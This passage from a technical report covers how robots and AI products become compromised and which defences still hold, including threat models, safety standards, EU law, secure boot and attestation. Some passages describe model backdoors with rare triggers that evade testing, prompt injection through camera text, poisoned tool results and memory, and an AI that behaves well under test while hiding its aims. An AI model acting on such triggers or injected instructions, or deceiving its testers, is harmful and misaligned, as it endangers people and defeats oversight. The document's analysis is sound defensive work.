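| Replaced command | Harm stops | Harm continues | The other robot is safe | They match |
| Aim acquired in training | Harm continues | Harm continues | The other robot does the same | They match |
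| Planted aim | Harm continues when the trigger is present | Harm continues when the trigger is present | The other robot does the same if it has the backdoor and receives the trigger | They match if the attack came before release, and differ if it came later |

No single test is enough to identify the cause. Restoring the software stops the harm whether the corrupt firmware was in the camera or the motor, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. Engineers should therefore supply truthful inputs first. Restoring everything at once may also erase evidence, and the supposedly clean copy may itself be corrupt, as Thompson showed with his compiler.

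Comparing a malfunctioning unit with an identical one is a poor way to find faults that the whole product line shares. Most 737 MAX aircraft flew normally because their sensors worked, although MCAS relied on a single sensor in all of them. Comparing a crashed aircraft with a healthy one would have revealed the faulty sensor but not the shared design flaw.

Backdoors can defeat all four tests. If the trigger is a word in a user's request, engineers who replace the request with a standard test command also remove the trigger. The harm stops, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that a false input caused it. An attacker can choose a trigger that appears in far fewer than one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but even at that rate, a trial of 100 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time and a trial of 3,000 would miss it about 5% of the time.

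The tests also cannot show whether training produced an aim by accident or an attacker planted it before release, because in either case the aim is in the weights and would appear in every copy. To find out which happened, investigators need records of the training data and of who could change it. Yampolskiy also raises the possibility that an advanced AI might behave well during tests and wait for a better opportunity. In that case, good behaviour during tests would be weak evidence about its aims.

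More than one explanation may be true at once. A robot could have both a corrupted camera and a poorly trained model, so engineers should repeat the tests after each repair.

### Does the explanation matter to the victim?

A person with a crushed hand has the same injury whether the cause was a false reading, altered firmware or the robot's training. The distinction between corruption and intent doesn't matter for the immediate response, which is to stop the robot and help the person. A mechanical limit on grip force would have protected the hand in each case.

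Knowing whether corruption or a harmful aim caused the harm helps prevent more of it, because the two need different repairs. Retraining the model doesn't fix corrupt motor firmware, and reinstalling the firmware doesn't remove a harmful aim from the model's weights. A broken sensor may affect only one robot, while a planted aim may affect every robot that uses the same model. The cause also matters for judging responsibility, since an attacker, a careless manufacturer and a mechanic who fitted a bad sensor have done different things.

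A remedy for one problem can make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future AI with general abilities, but a simple version of the problem applies to the cup-washing robot. If its maker responds to the injury by training it to follow its operator's instructions more faithfully, an intruder who can impersonate the operator will also get a more obedient robot.

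Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable, and recommend robustness, control methods and good governance to reduce it. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI as an untrusted insider, by monitoring it and limiting its access, in case its training has failed. These limits would also restrict an intruder who controls the model, unless the intruder can change them too.

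## How do researchers and regulators assess these failures?

Before a robot enters service, engineers use several methods to look for ways it could fail. These methods can be compared using one example, the wheeled ground robot in the threat model that Nagaraja and colleagues published in April 2026. A user types a task into a nearby server, which adds a description of the scene and sends both to a language model in the cloud. The server turns the model's plan into commands and sends them to the robot over a wireless link.

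### Following the data

Threat modelling by data flow begins with a diagram of where data enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. The analyst draws trust boundaries around the parts the owner controls and examines every place where data crosses one. Nagaraja and colleagues drew one boundary around the server and another around the robot, and found six crossings: the links to the user, the language model, an external camera and outside services such as maps; the wireless link to the robot; and the robot's contact with its surroundings.

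They then applied a standard checklist, STRIDE, at each crossing. Its letters stand for spoofing (using a false identity), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. At the wireless link, someone could pose as the server or replay an old command that is no longer safe. Jamming the link could cause a robot with no fail-safe to keep repeating its last action. At the user's screen, altered status messages could hide a dangerous movement from the only person who could stop it.

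The analysis traces three routes from the outside world to unsafe movement:

- A user types a hostile instruction, the language model returns a dangerous plan, and the server passes it on because nothing checks what the plan means.
- Someone places text in front of the external camera. The server includes it in the scene description, and the language model treats it as an instruction.
- The language model consults an outside service, which returns a false rule, for example that obstacle avoidance is suspended in this area. The server has no record that the model consulted anything.

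A language model makes attacks through a robot's camera more dangerous. In an older robot, a misleading image might make the software mistake one object for another, but in a robot that uses a language model, it can change the whole plan. Hostile text can also persist in the system's memory, as with the invoice assistant.

Nagaraja and colleagues found that the system keeps no logs at any crossing that would reveal tampering. After an accident, investigators could not tell whether the cause was the user's instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or interference on the network.

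The researchers did not test any of the attack routes on a physical robot. They support each route with published attacks on other systems, which makes it credible but does not show how often it would work on this one. Some findings also follow from the design they chose to analyse. Its server does not check whether a plan is safe, so a dangerous plan always gets through. Adding a plan checker such as RoboGuard would change the result.

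The threat model also excludes groups of robots, tampering with the language model before its release, and attackers who already have privileged access to the computers. Much of the malware in this report is therefore outside its scope, because altered firmware or a corrupted package often gives the intruder privileged access from the start.

### Attack trees

An attack tree divides an attacker's goal into smaller ones. The attacker must achieve all of the smaller goals at an "and" junction, but only one at an "or" junction. For the hostile instruction, Nagaraja and colleagues drew a tree with three goals joined by "and". The attacker must get the instruction into the system, the model must respond with an unsafe plan, and the system must fail to catch the plan.

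Suppose the attacker can deliver the instruction with probability 0.5, and the model then produces an unsafe plan with probability 0.1. These numbers are illustrative. Without a checker, the attack succeeds with probability 0.05. A checker that catches 95% of unsafe plans reduces this to

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025

which looks like a twentyfold improvement. Now add an "or" branch that the tree left out: with probability 0.01, an intruder alters the program that sends commands to the robot, and so bypasses the checker. If the two attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.06 without the checker and 0.0125 with it, so the checker makes the robot only about five times safer. A missing branch can make a protection look much better than it is, and the tree itself gives no warning that a branch is missing.

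### Starting from the unsafe movement

STPA-Sec avoids some of this problem by working in the opposite direction. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed it as a security version of STPA, the method in Thomas's slides on the Learjet accident. The analysts first decide which losses they must prevent, such as an injury. They then look at each command in the system and ask when giving it, or failing to give it, would be dangerous. They look for causes, accidental or deliberate, only after that.

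The table does this for one of the ground robot's commands, the order to stop.

| How the stop command becomes unsafe | What the robot does | A corruption that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | Drives on although a person is ahead | Altered camera software removes the person from the scene |
| It comes when stopping is dangerous | Stops in the path of a forklift | False sensor data adds an obstacle |
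| It comes too late | Stops after reaching the person | Altered server software delays the message |
| It ends too soon | Moves off while the person is still there | Someone replays an old command to continue |

This table applies regardless of where the intruder started, so it includes attackers who already control the server. It also covers accidents, since a dirty lens could hide the person too.

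STPA-Sec also has weaknesses. The table does not show whether each corruption would be easy or would take a team of experts, and someone who looks only at movements could overlook a stolen password that makes the next attack possible. Data-flow analysis is better at finding the ways attackers get in, so the two methods work well together. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that studying cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and motors.

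They also suggest measurements such as how quickly a hardware interlock responds and how often a robot recovers from deliberately introduced faults. These tests provide real numbers, but a robot that recovers from 99% of randomly chosen faults could still fail every time if an attacker knows which faults are in the other 1%.

### Why the usual arithmetic fails under attack

Suppose a robot has two safety layers. One fails once in 100 demands and the other once in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the robot needs to stop. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together with probability

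0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 demands. Now suppose there is a probability of 0.001 that an intruder has disabled both. The probability of joint failure becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101

which is about a hundred times higher. All these numbers are illustrative, but the effect is general: a small chance of a shared cause can outweigh two good layers.

Improving the layers then reduces the risk of joint failure very little. If engineers make the first layer ten times more reliable, the joint failure probability falls from about 0.00101 to 0.00100. Halving the chance of a successful attack would nearly halve that probability.

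Investigators can use the same numbers after an accident. If both layers fail on the same demand, the probability that an intruder had disabled them is 0.001 / 0.00101, or about 99%. An investigator who attributed the accident to two independent breakdowns would almost certainly be wrong in this example. In practice, both layers can also fail from an innocent shared cause, such as a failed power supply.

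Safety engineers already allow for failures with a shared cause. If 5% of the better layer's failures also disable the other layer, both fail about six times in 100,000 demands instead of once. Engineers can estimate that 5% from experience with similar equipment. They have no comparable way to estimate the chance of an attack, because an intruder chooses the target, learns from failed attempts and may go elsewhere when the defences improve. Successful attacks may also remain hidden, so records of attacks are incomplete.

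Past experience can also go out of date quickly. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a post by the security firm IOActive, describes tests in which an AI tool examined a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The tool received only each product's name and access to the product, and it found 38 flaws with people guiding the process. IOActive concludes that attackers no longer need years of specialist training. The firm has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security assessments and worked with the tool's developer. If the conclusion is even partly right, though, attack rates from 2017 are a poor guide to the present.

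A sound calculation would therefore use a range. If the chance of an attack on the two-layer robot is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the joint failure probability is between 0.00002 and 0.01. The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest, and nearly all of that difference comes from the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure.

The average also does not show how the failures are distributed. If each of 1,000 robots has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, attackers could usually control about one of them. But if all the robots receive the same updates, there could be a 0.1% chance that attackers control every robot at once. The expected number of compromised robots is one in both cases, but a city or hospital would have to prepare for very different emergencies.

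### Standards for faults and standards for attackers

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, is built around failure rates and assigns safety functions one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 2 allows failure on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, and level 4 on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Judged by failure rate alone, the two independent layers together would just reach level 4, but only level 2 once the possible intruder is included.

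The standard covers random breakdowns, sets rules for how engineers develop software, and calls for a security analysis if deliberate interference is reasonably foreseeable. But its levels do not measure how hard a system is to break into.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial security, defines four security levels by type of attacker instead of failure rate. Level 1 is protection against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 is protection against skilled attackers who have extensive resources and know industrial systems well. Using these levels doesn't require estimating a probability, but someone still has to decide which kind of attacker a factory should expect. The series also calls for dividing a plant into zones and controlling the connections between them, so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't directly reach a safety controller. Triton's victims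 lacked effective separation of this kind.

A high level on one scale does not imply a high level on the other. A safety controller might almost never break down and still accept new code from anyone on the network. The two kinds of standard can also conflict. Security depends on frequent updates, but a safety assessment applies only to the version of the software the assessors examined, and an update that fixes a flaw also changes that software.

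For factory robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes the functional safety requirements more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can therefore no longer treat an unprotected network connection as only a problem for the customer's IT department.

### Severity scores

When researchers report a flaw, they often rate it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much this damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The base score has no separate term for injuries.

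Take a flaw that anyone on the same local network can use without a password or any help from the user. The ease of attack contributes

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

to the score. Serious damage to just one of the three properties contributes 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The total is 6.43, which the system rounds up to 6.5.

An office printer that reveals all its stored documents would get this score for lost confidentiality, and a robot arm whose separation limit a stranger can change would get the same score for lost integrity. A maintenance team that fixes flaws in order of score would therefore have no reason to fix the arm first.

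CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, lets analysts record that a vulnerability endangers people, and lets owners raise the score for their own installation. But the base score still has no separate component for this danger, so someone who looks only at that score can miss it.

The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), to which IOActive contributed in 2018, was a response to this problem. IOActive says the system accounts for safety, the robot's environment and later effects on the physical system. That would give the maintenance team a reason to put the arm first, and to treat an arm beside workers as more urgent than one behind a fence. Scoring this way also requires more judgment, because someone has to predict what the robot could do to people nearby.

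The general CVSS score for a robot's flaw is not always low. The lawnmower in IOActive's tests had a service that gave anyone full control without a password, and this flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. A file server with an equally bad flaw could also score 10, even though the lawnmower has blades that could injure someone. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away. The danger to its wearer depends mainly on how far the motors can force a joint, which is determined by the machine's mechanical limits as well as the flaw.

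### What the law requires of manufacturers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that a machine needs to meet the safety rules, and to protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard, and the control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it.

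Several of the detailed rules match failures in the robot arm example. One prohibits uncontrolled changes to settings if they create a hazard, which would include an altered separation limit. Another prohibits anything that prevents the machine from stopping once someone has given the command, which would include a blocked stop. A third requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to danger.

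The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and new safety software versions, and the log must cover five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in machines that learn or change their own behaviour, data on safety decisions must remain available for one year. These records could supply much of the evidence that Nagaraja and colleagues found missing. But the rules on evidence do not require the log to be stored where an intruder cannot reach it, and a log on a compromised computer could be forged.

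The regulation has large gaps in its scope. It excludes machinery specially designed for military or police use, most road vehicles, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes many household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so the cup-washing robot might fall outside it. Machines already on the market under the old directive, including many factory robots, do not have to meet the new requirements.

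In July 2026 the European Union stopped applying most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery. Those requirements address attacks by third parties, among other risks. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show that they comply by following the AI Act's standards, according to the amendments reproduced in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

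The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the transfer concerning because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards used to do. The same package of amendments moved the AI Act's own rules for high-risk products to 2 August 2028, so the transfer alone does not delay the start. The risk is that the Commission misses the deadline or writes weaker requirements. The general duty to protect software against corruption still applies to AI in machinery from January 2027.

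The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills part of the gap for household robots, since it covers most products with software that connect to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Its main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include handling newly discovered flaws during a support period. A manufacturer that stopped answering researchers, as Unitree did in 2025, would then find its silence much harder to justify.

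Military robots come under different rules. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons and calls for testing and design that reduce the risk of unintended attacks. Its definition of a failure includes enemy cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration, so a corrupted weapon is one of the failures to prepare for. But the directive is an internal policy that assigns duties to officials, and it does not provide compensation for people injured by a compromised weapon.

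### Who pays when an intruder caused the corruption

Suppose an intruder replaces the motor firmware in a factory robot arm first sold in 2027, and the arm breaks a worker's hand. The intruder is to blame, but the worker may never identify them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, gives the worker a claim against the manufacturer if a defect in the arm helped cause the injury. The intruder's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

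A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. The break-in alone does not prove a defect, but there is a strong case that an arm is defective if it accepts firmware from anyone. If the arm was well protected and the intruder used a method that nobody could have foreseen, the worker may have no claim under the directive and would have to rely on other national law.

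The worker normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which could be very difficult if the arm's own records indicate that it worked correctly. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not. It also presumes a defect if the worker shows that the arm did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the Machinery Regulation's duty to protect software could be such a requirement. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the worker may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

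A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use that defence when the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that knows about a flaw and could fix it with an update takes a legal risk by doing nothing. If it offered the update and the factory never installed it, the worker's case is weaker, but the factory's mistake would not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect that already existed.

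The maker of the motor controller may be liable too, if the defect was in that component. The factory cannot claim for ruined workpieces under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover property used exclusively for work.

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to put it into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The 1985 directive still applies to anything sold earlier.

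An injured person must normally bring a claim within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If a worker's accident first looked like human error, the three years do not begin until there is reason to suspect the robot arm. But the right to compensation usually ends ten years after the arm reached the market, even if nobody has discovered the altered firmware by then.

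## Which protections still work after software is compromised?

Compensation for a broken hand comes only after the injury. Preventing the injury requires protections that still work when the software around them fails, and these differ in how much they rely on. A metal block relies only on the metal, while attestation needs a chip, a secret key, a network and an uncompromised computer at the other end. The table lists the protections roughly in order, from those that rely on the least to those that rely on the most.

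| Protection | What must be intact | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical stop or weak motor | The metal and the motor | Limits on reach, force and speed |
| Hard-wired stop | The switch, the wiring and the brakes | Loss of power when someone presses a button |
| Independent sensor with its own circuit | The sensor, the wiring and the brakes | A stop when a simple measurement crosses a line |
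| Simplex architecture | A small controller, its sensors and its control of the motors | Staying in states from which the machine can recover |
| Secure boot | The start-up code, the stored key and the maker's signing key | Only approved software starts |
| Attestation | The measuring chip, its key and an outside computer | An outsider learns which software started |
| Recovery | A clean copy and the code that restores it | A return to approved software |

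### Limits outside the software

An intruder who controls every program in a robot arm cannot make its motors stronger. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation formula, also lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate. A designer can choose motors and gears that keep the arm below those limits no matter what commands the software sends.

Suppose the moving part of an arm has a mass of 5 kg. At 1.0 m/s its energy is

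½ × 5 × 1.0² = 2.5 joules

and at 2.0 m/s it is 10 joules. If the speed limit is a stored number, an intruder who doubles it makes a collision four times as energetic. If the gears cannot turn faster than 1.0 m/s requires, changing the number achieves nothing. The drawback is that a slow, weak arm can do less work, so factories put their heavy robots behind fences instead.

A hard-wired emergency stop breaks the circuit that powers the motors. In many robot arms, the same current holds spring-loaded brakes open, so cutting it also closes the brakes. Designers usually wire two switches in series so that one can still break the circuit if the other's contacts weld together. The stop doesn't rely on software, so an intruder has no message to block. An emergency stop that works through software, like those Maggi and colleagues warned about in 2017, can look the same to a worker but lacks this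 protection.

A light curtain works automatically, so it doesn't depend on someone pressing a button in time. It is a row of light beams with its own circuit, which cuts the power when a person interrupts a beam. In the separation example, corrupted firmware made the scanner overstate distances by 0.50 m. A light curtain 1.10 m from the arm would still have stopped the arm at the right distance. The position of the curtain's posts sets that distance, not a stored number, so an intruder would have to move the posts to change it.

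However, the posts have to be far enough away for the fastest speed the arm can reach, not the fastest its software normally allows. If altered software can double the arm's speed, as in the earlier example, the curtain has to be 2.28 m away, unless the factory adds an independent switch that cuts the power if the arm exceeds 1.0 m/s.

A safety system's independence is also easy to lose. The refinery's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary control computers, but engineers programmed them from a workstation that intruders could reach. Adding a cable for remote maintenance can create the same weakness in a robot years after its designers finished their safety analysis.

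### Why hardware cannot enforce a rule about meaning

A relay responds to voltage and a spring to force, so neither can enforce a rule that a chatbot must not give dangerous medical advice. "Take four tablets" may be correct for one medicine and fatal for another, but the words and the electrical signals that carry them are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires a person or another program, at present, to interpret the sentence in context, and an intruder may be able to compromise that program.

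A second program can still help if it runs on a separate computer that the intruder hasn't reached. Hardware can also disconnect a server to stop its dangerous advice, but this also stops all its useful advice.

Rules about meaning sometimes have consequences that an outside system can measure. The company with the invoice assistant could ask its bank to hold any payment above €500 until a manager approves it by telephone. The bank's computers would then enforce the limit, so the altered tool connection could no longer send €20,000. But the bank would still pay €300 to a stranger, because €300 is below the limit and the bank does not know who the company's suppliers are.

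For robots, Feng and colleagues recommend testing each planned action against physical constraints while keeping the checks on meaning and context.

### A simple controller in reserve

Cutting the power is not safe for every machine. A drone will fall, and a humanoid robot may fall too. Such machines need a backup controller that can take over when the main software fails.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be a trained model that nobody can fully verify, does the ordinary work. A simple controller does much less, perhaps only braking to a halt, but engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A small program decides which of them commands the motors. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers have a more sophisticated normal controller and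 a backup based on the older 747.

Let R be the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. Let F(x, T) be all the states that the machine could reach from its present state x within T seconds, the time until the next check. The switching rule is

- if F(x, T) lies entirely within R, leave the complex controller in charge;
- otherwise, switch to the simple controller now.

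Suppose a robot vehicle is driving towards a wall at 2.0 m/s. Its motors can speed it up by at most 2 m/s every second, its brakes can slow it at the same rate, and the decision program checks every 0.1 s. Braking from 2.0 m/s takes

2.0² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m

but switching at 1.0 m would be unsafe, because the complex controller might accelerate before the next check. In 0.1 s the vehicle could cover 0.21 m and reach 2.2 m/s, from which it needs 1.21 m to stop. The decision program must therefore switch when the wall is less than 1.42 m away.

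The calculation uses the limits of the motors and does not depend on the complex controller's code, so the vehicle would stop before the wall whether that code was a well-trained model, a model with a backdoor or malware.

#### How a compromise defeats it

The guarantee holds only while the other parts of the calculation are correct. If altered sensor firmware overstates the distance by 0.50 m, the system switches to the simple controller when the wall is actually 0.92 m away. The controller brakes as hard as it can, but the vehicle still hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

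A false description of the machine has a similar effect. Suppose worn brakes, or a change to the braking firmware, reduce the braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s per second, but the rule still assumes 2. If the rule lets a vehicle continue when it is 1.42 m from the wall, the vehicle could be 1.21 m away and moving at 2.2 m/s by the next check. Even if it braked then, it would hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

If both controllers and the decision program run on one computer, malware with full control of that computer can rewrite all three. Putting the decision program and the simple controller on a separate chip helps only if the complex controller has no other connection to the motors. An intruder who cannot defeat the simple controller might still trigger it repeatedly, so that the vehicle keeps stopping and never does its job.

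#### Restarting before the damage is done

The design in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks* (Abdi et al., 2018) relies on the fact that a heavy machine cannot become dangerous instantly, even when an intruder fully controls its software. In one version, a timer that the ordinary software cannot alter keeps restarting the computer. After each restart, clean software controls the machine, calculates how long the machine would stay safe under the worst possible commands, and sets the timer before the ordinary software starts.

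Suppose the robot vehicle is standing still, 5 m from the wall. If an intruder accelerates it for t seconds, it covers t² metres and needs another t² to brake. It can recover as long as

2t² ≤ 5

which gives about 1.58 s. If a restart takes 0.5 s, and the motors may keep accelerating during that time, the timer must run for no more than 1.08 s. A vehicle closer to the wall would have less time, and might have to stay under the clean software's control until it had backed away.

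Abdi and colleagues tested their approach on a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and on a simulated system for controlling a warehouse's temperature. Their emulated attacks did not push either system past its safety limits. The design does not need to detect malware, and it still works if an intruder returns after every restart. However, it needs accurate sensors and a machine that can withstand the interruptions.

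### Signed firmware and secure boot

Firmware signing and secure boot aim to keep altered software from starting. Both begin with a hash function, H, which calculates a file's fingerprint, as the file integrity check for a model's weights does. Nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

Before releasing a firmware update, the maker calculates its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Secure boot then proceeds in steps:

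1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the factory built into the chip. Later software cannot change it.
2. This program calculates the hash of the next program, the loader, and uses the public key to verify the loader's signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the loader starts. It verifies the operating system in the same way, and the operating system verifies the control software.
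4. If a signature is invalid, the device refuses to run that program and stops, or restores a clean copy.

The small program at the beginning is a root of trust, a component that must be correct for any of the later checks to work. The factory arm that Maggi and colleagues tested had no such checks.

A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's key signed the file, but it doesn't prove the file is safe. If an intruder gets malicious code into the maker's build system, the maker may sign that code too. The altered Amazon Q extension reached users this way, through an official release.

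Old firmware is also a problem because its signature is still valid. If version 5 fixes a serious flaw in version 4, an intruder could reinstall version 4 and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the device can keep a counter that only goes up and reject any version numbered below it.

### Attestation

Secure boot makes its decision inside the device. Attestation lets a computer outside the device make its own.

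The device first needs a record that later software cannot rewrite. A protected chip holds a register, a small piece of memory that returns to a fixed value only when the device restarts. Before each component runs, the program that is about to start it calculates its hash and sends it to the chip, which updates the register:

new = H(old || H(component))

The symbol || means that the chip joins the two values together. If a robot loads a loader, L, and then a controller, C, the register goes from its starting value r₀ to

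r₁ = H(r₀ || H(L)) and r₂ = H(r₁ || H(C))

Software can add a value to this running hash, but it has no command to set the register directly. If someone has altered L, r₁ is different, and so is every later value. The altered loader can send false values from then on, but to reach the correct r₂, it would have to find an input that makes the hash function produce r₂, and nobody knows a practical way to do this. The order of the components also matters, because loading C before L gives a different final value.

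The outside computer, called the verifier, then questions the device:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
2. The protected chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that the device's other software cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure that the number is the one it just sent.
4. It compares the register's value with a list of known values for approved software.

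Without the fresh number, an intruder could replay an answer from before the compromise, much as Stuxnet replayed old measurements. The list also needs regular maintenance because every legitimate update produces a new value. A verifier with last month's list would reject a robot that has just received a security fix.

A failed check stops a robot only if something outside the robot acts on the result, for instance by withholding the day's tasks or keeping a relay open so that the motors have no power.

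### The same checks for model weights

A model's weights can go through the same process. The maker signs the file, and the computer verifies the signature and adds H(weights) to the running hash before loading the model. The verifier can then tell whether the computer loaded the approved model.

Hashing a model's weights takes longer than hashing a loader because the weights are larger. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, so a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs 7 seconds to check it. That delay is acceptable once at start-up but not before every answer.

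Engineers can divide the file into blocks (for example, 3,500 blocks of 4 megabytes each) and hash each one. They then hash the results in pairs until a single value remains, and sign only that value. To check one block, the computer hashes it and combines the result with about 12 stored hashes. This lets it check a few blocks at a time while the model runs, and catch some of the memory errors that error correction misses. But the check is reliable only if the program that reads the blocks from the graphics processor is intact.

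Checking the weights alone would leave out much of an AI product. The running hash can also cover the invoice assistant's system prompt, filters, tool connections and permission settings, as well as any small set of added numbers like the one that carried the MuTRAP backdoor. The assistant's memory is harder to check because it changes during normal use, so it has no fixed correct value. The company could instead require an employee's signature on every new supplier account number, so that the assistant could not store a false one after reading a hostile email.

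As with an ordinary file check, a backdoor from before release would pass every step of this process.

### Code that changes after the check

Secure boot and attestation examine code at one moment, usually just before it starts. Triton modified a safety controller's firmware in memory, and fast16 rewrote engineering programs as they loaded. A robot might start cleanly on Monday and be infected through a flaw in its network software on Tuesday. It could still pass attestation on Wednesday, because nothing has added the malware to the running hash. Restarting the robot would remove malware that exists only in memory but would not fix the flaw.

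An attacker may be able to exploit even the gap between checking a program and loading it. Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers build into larger processors, had a flaw of this kind. According to its specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, Caliptra stores measurements of the code that a chip starts and reports them in signed attestations. The specification calls for designers to use its reference code unmodified, so many experts can examine the same code, but a flaw in it may affect several companies' chips at once.

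Anthropic found a flaw in Caliptra's firmware update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The maintainers fixed it before Anthropic published its findings. The description fits *CVE-2026-11835*, which Caliptra (2026) published on 4 August, but Help Net Security doesn't give a CVE number to confirm the match.

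The flaw in that record allowed someone to change firmware after Caliptra verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation, which is meant to reveal such changes, still reported the hash of the original version, so an outside verifier would have seen an approved value while the chip ran different firmware.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker first needed control of the firmware in another processor on the same chip, with access to a particular area of unprotected memory. This partly explains why the flaw scored only 5.6 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's read-only start-up code, but not version 2.1.2. Manufacturers normally build such code into the chip, so a new version may do little for chips that already exist. It isn't clear whether any chips with the affected versions had reached customers.

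*CVE-2026-5818* (Caliptra, 2026), published in June, describes another flaw in Caliptra. A program misread the result of a check, which let someone bypass the verification of certain firmware during an update. In both cases the cryptography was sound, but an ordinary mistake in the surrounding code let unverified firmware through.

#### Searching trusted code for mistakes

Anthropic found its Caliptra flaw while testing how well AI models detect logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four programs containing 21 known bugs. The model reviewed the code as an agent in one method and tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct in another.

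When the model had to work out the rules itself, it found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting proofs. When the researchers told it which rule to check, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. Developers of a root of trust may therefore benefit from writing their rules down. The flaw in CVE-2026-11835, for example, broke a short rule: "The code that runs must be the code that passed the check."

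Memorisation may have inflated some of the results. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs that were public by the end of 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found five by reviewing the code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none. The improvement seems real, but attackers can also run this kind of search on any published code.

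### Protect, detect and recover

Since some attacks will get past the checks, a device also needs a way back. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), usually known by the number SP 800-193, divide the work into three parts:

- **Protect.** The device accepts a firmware change only after verifying that it comes from an authorised source.
- **Detect.** The device checks whether its firmware or critical data has become corrupt, ideally before using it.
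- **Recover.** The device restores its firmware and critical data to a known good state.

The guidelines apply to computers in general, but their coverage of critical data is especially useful for robots. The 1.10 m separation limit is data, so restoring only the arm's programs would leave the arm following the intruder's limit of 0.78 m.

Recovery needs a clean copy of the software that the intruder cannot change. If the copy is on the same disk as the working version, malware with full control of the computer can alter both. A signature check would reveal that the copy is corrupt, but the device would have nothing to restore. The copy should be in memory that the running software cannot write to, and the program that restores it needs the same protection. Newer versions of Caliptra include separate roots of trust for updates and for recovery.

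An old clean copy may still contain the flaw that let the intruder in. The intruder can then return as soon as the device reconnects, so the owner should install the fix while the device is still offline.

Feng and colleagues treat recoverability as separate from robustness because a robot's actions are often irreversible. Backups can restore deleted files on a server, but they can't repair a hand that a robot has crushed. A compromised robot should therefore have its motors off, or remain under a simple trusted controller, until recovery is complete.

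### When signatures become easier to forge

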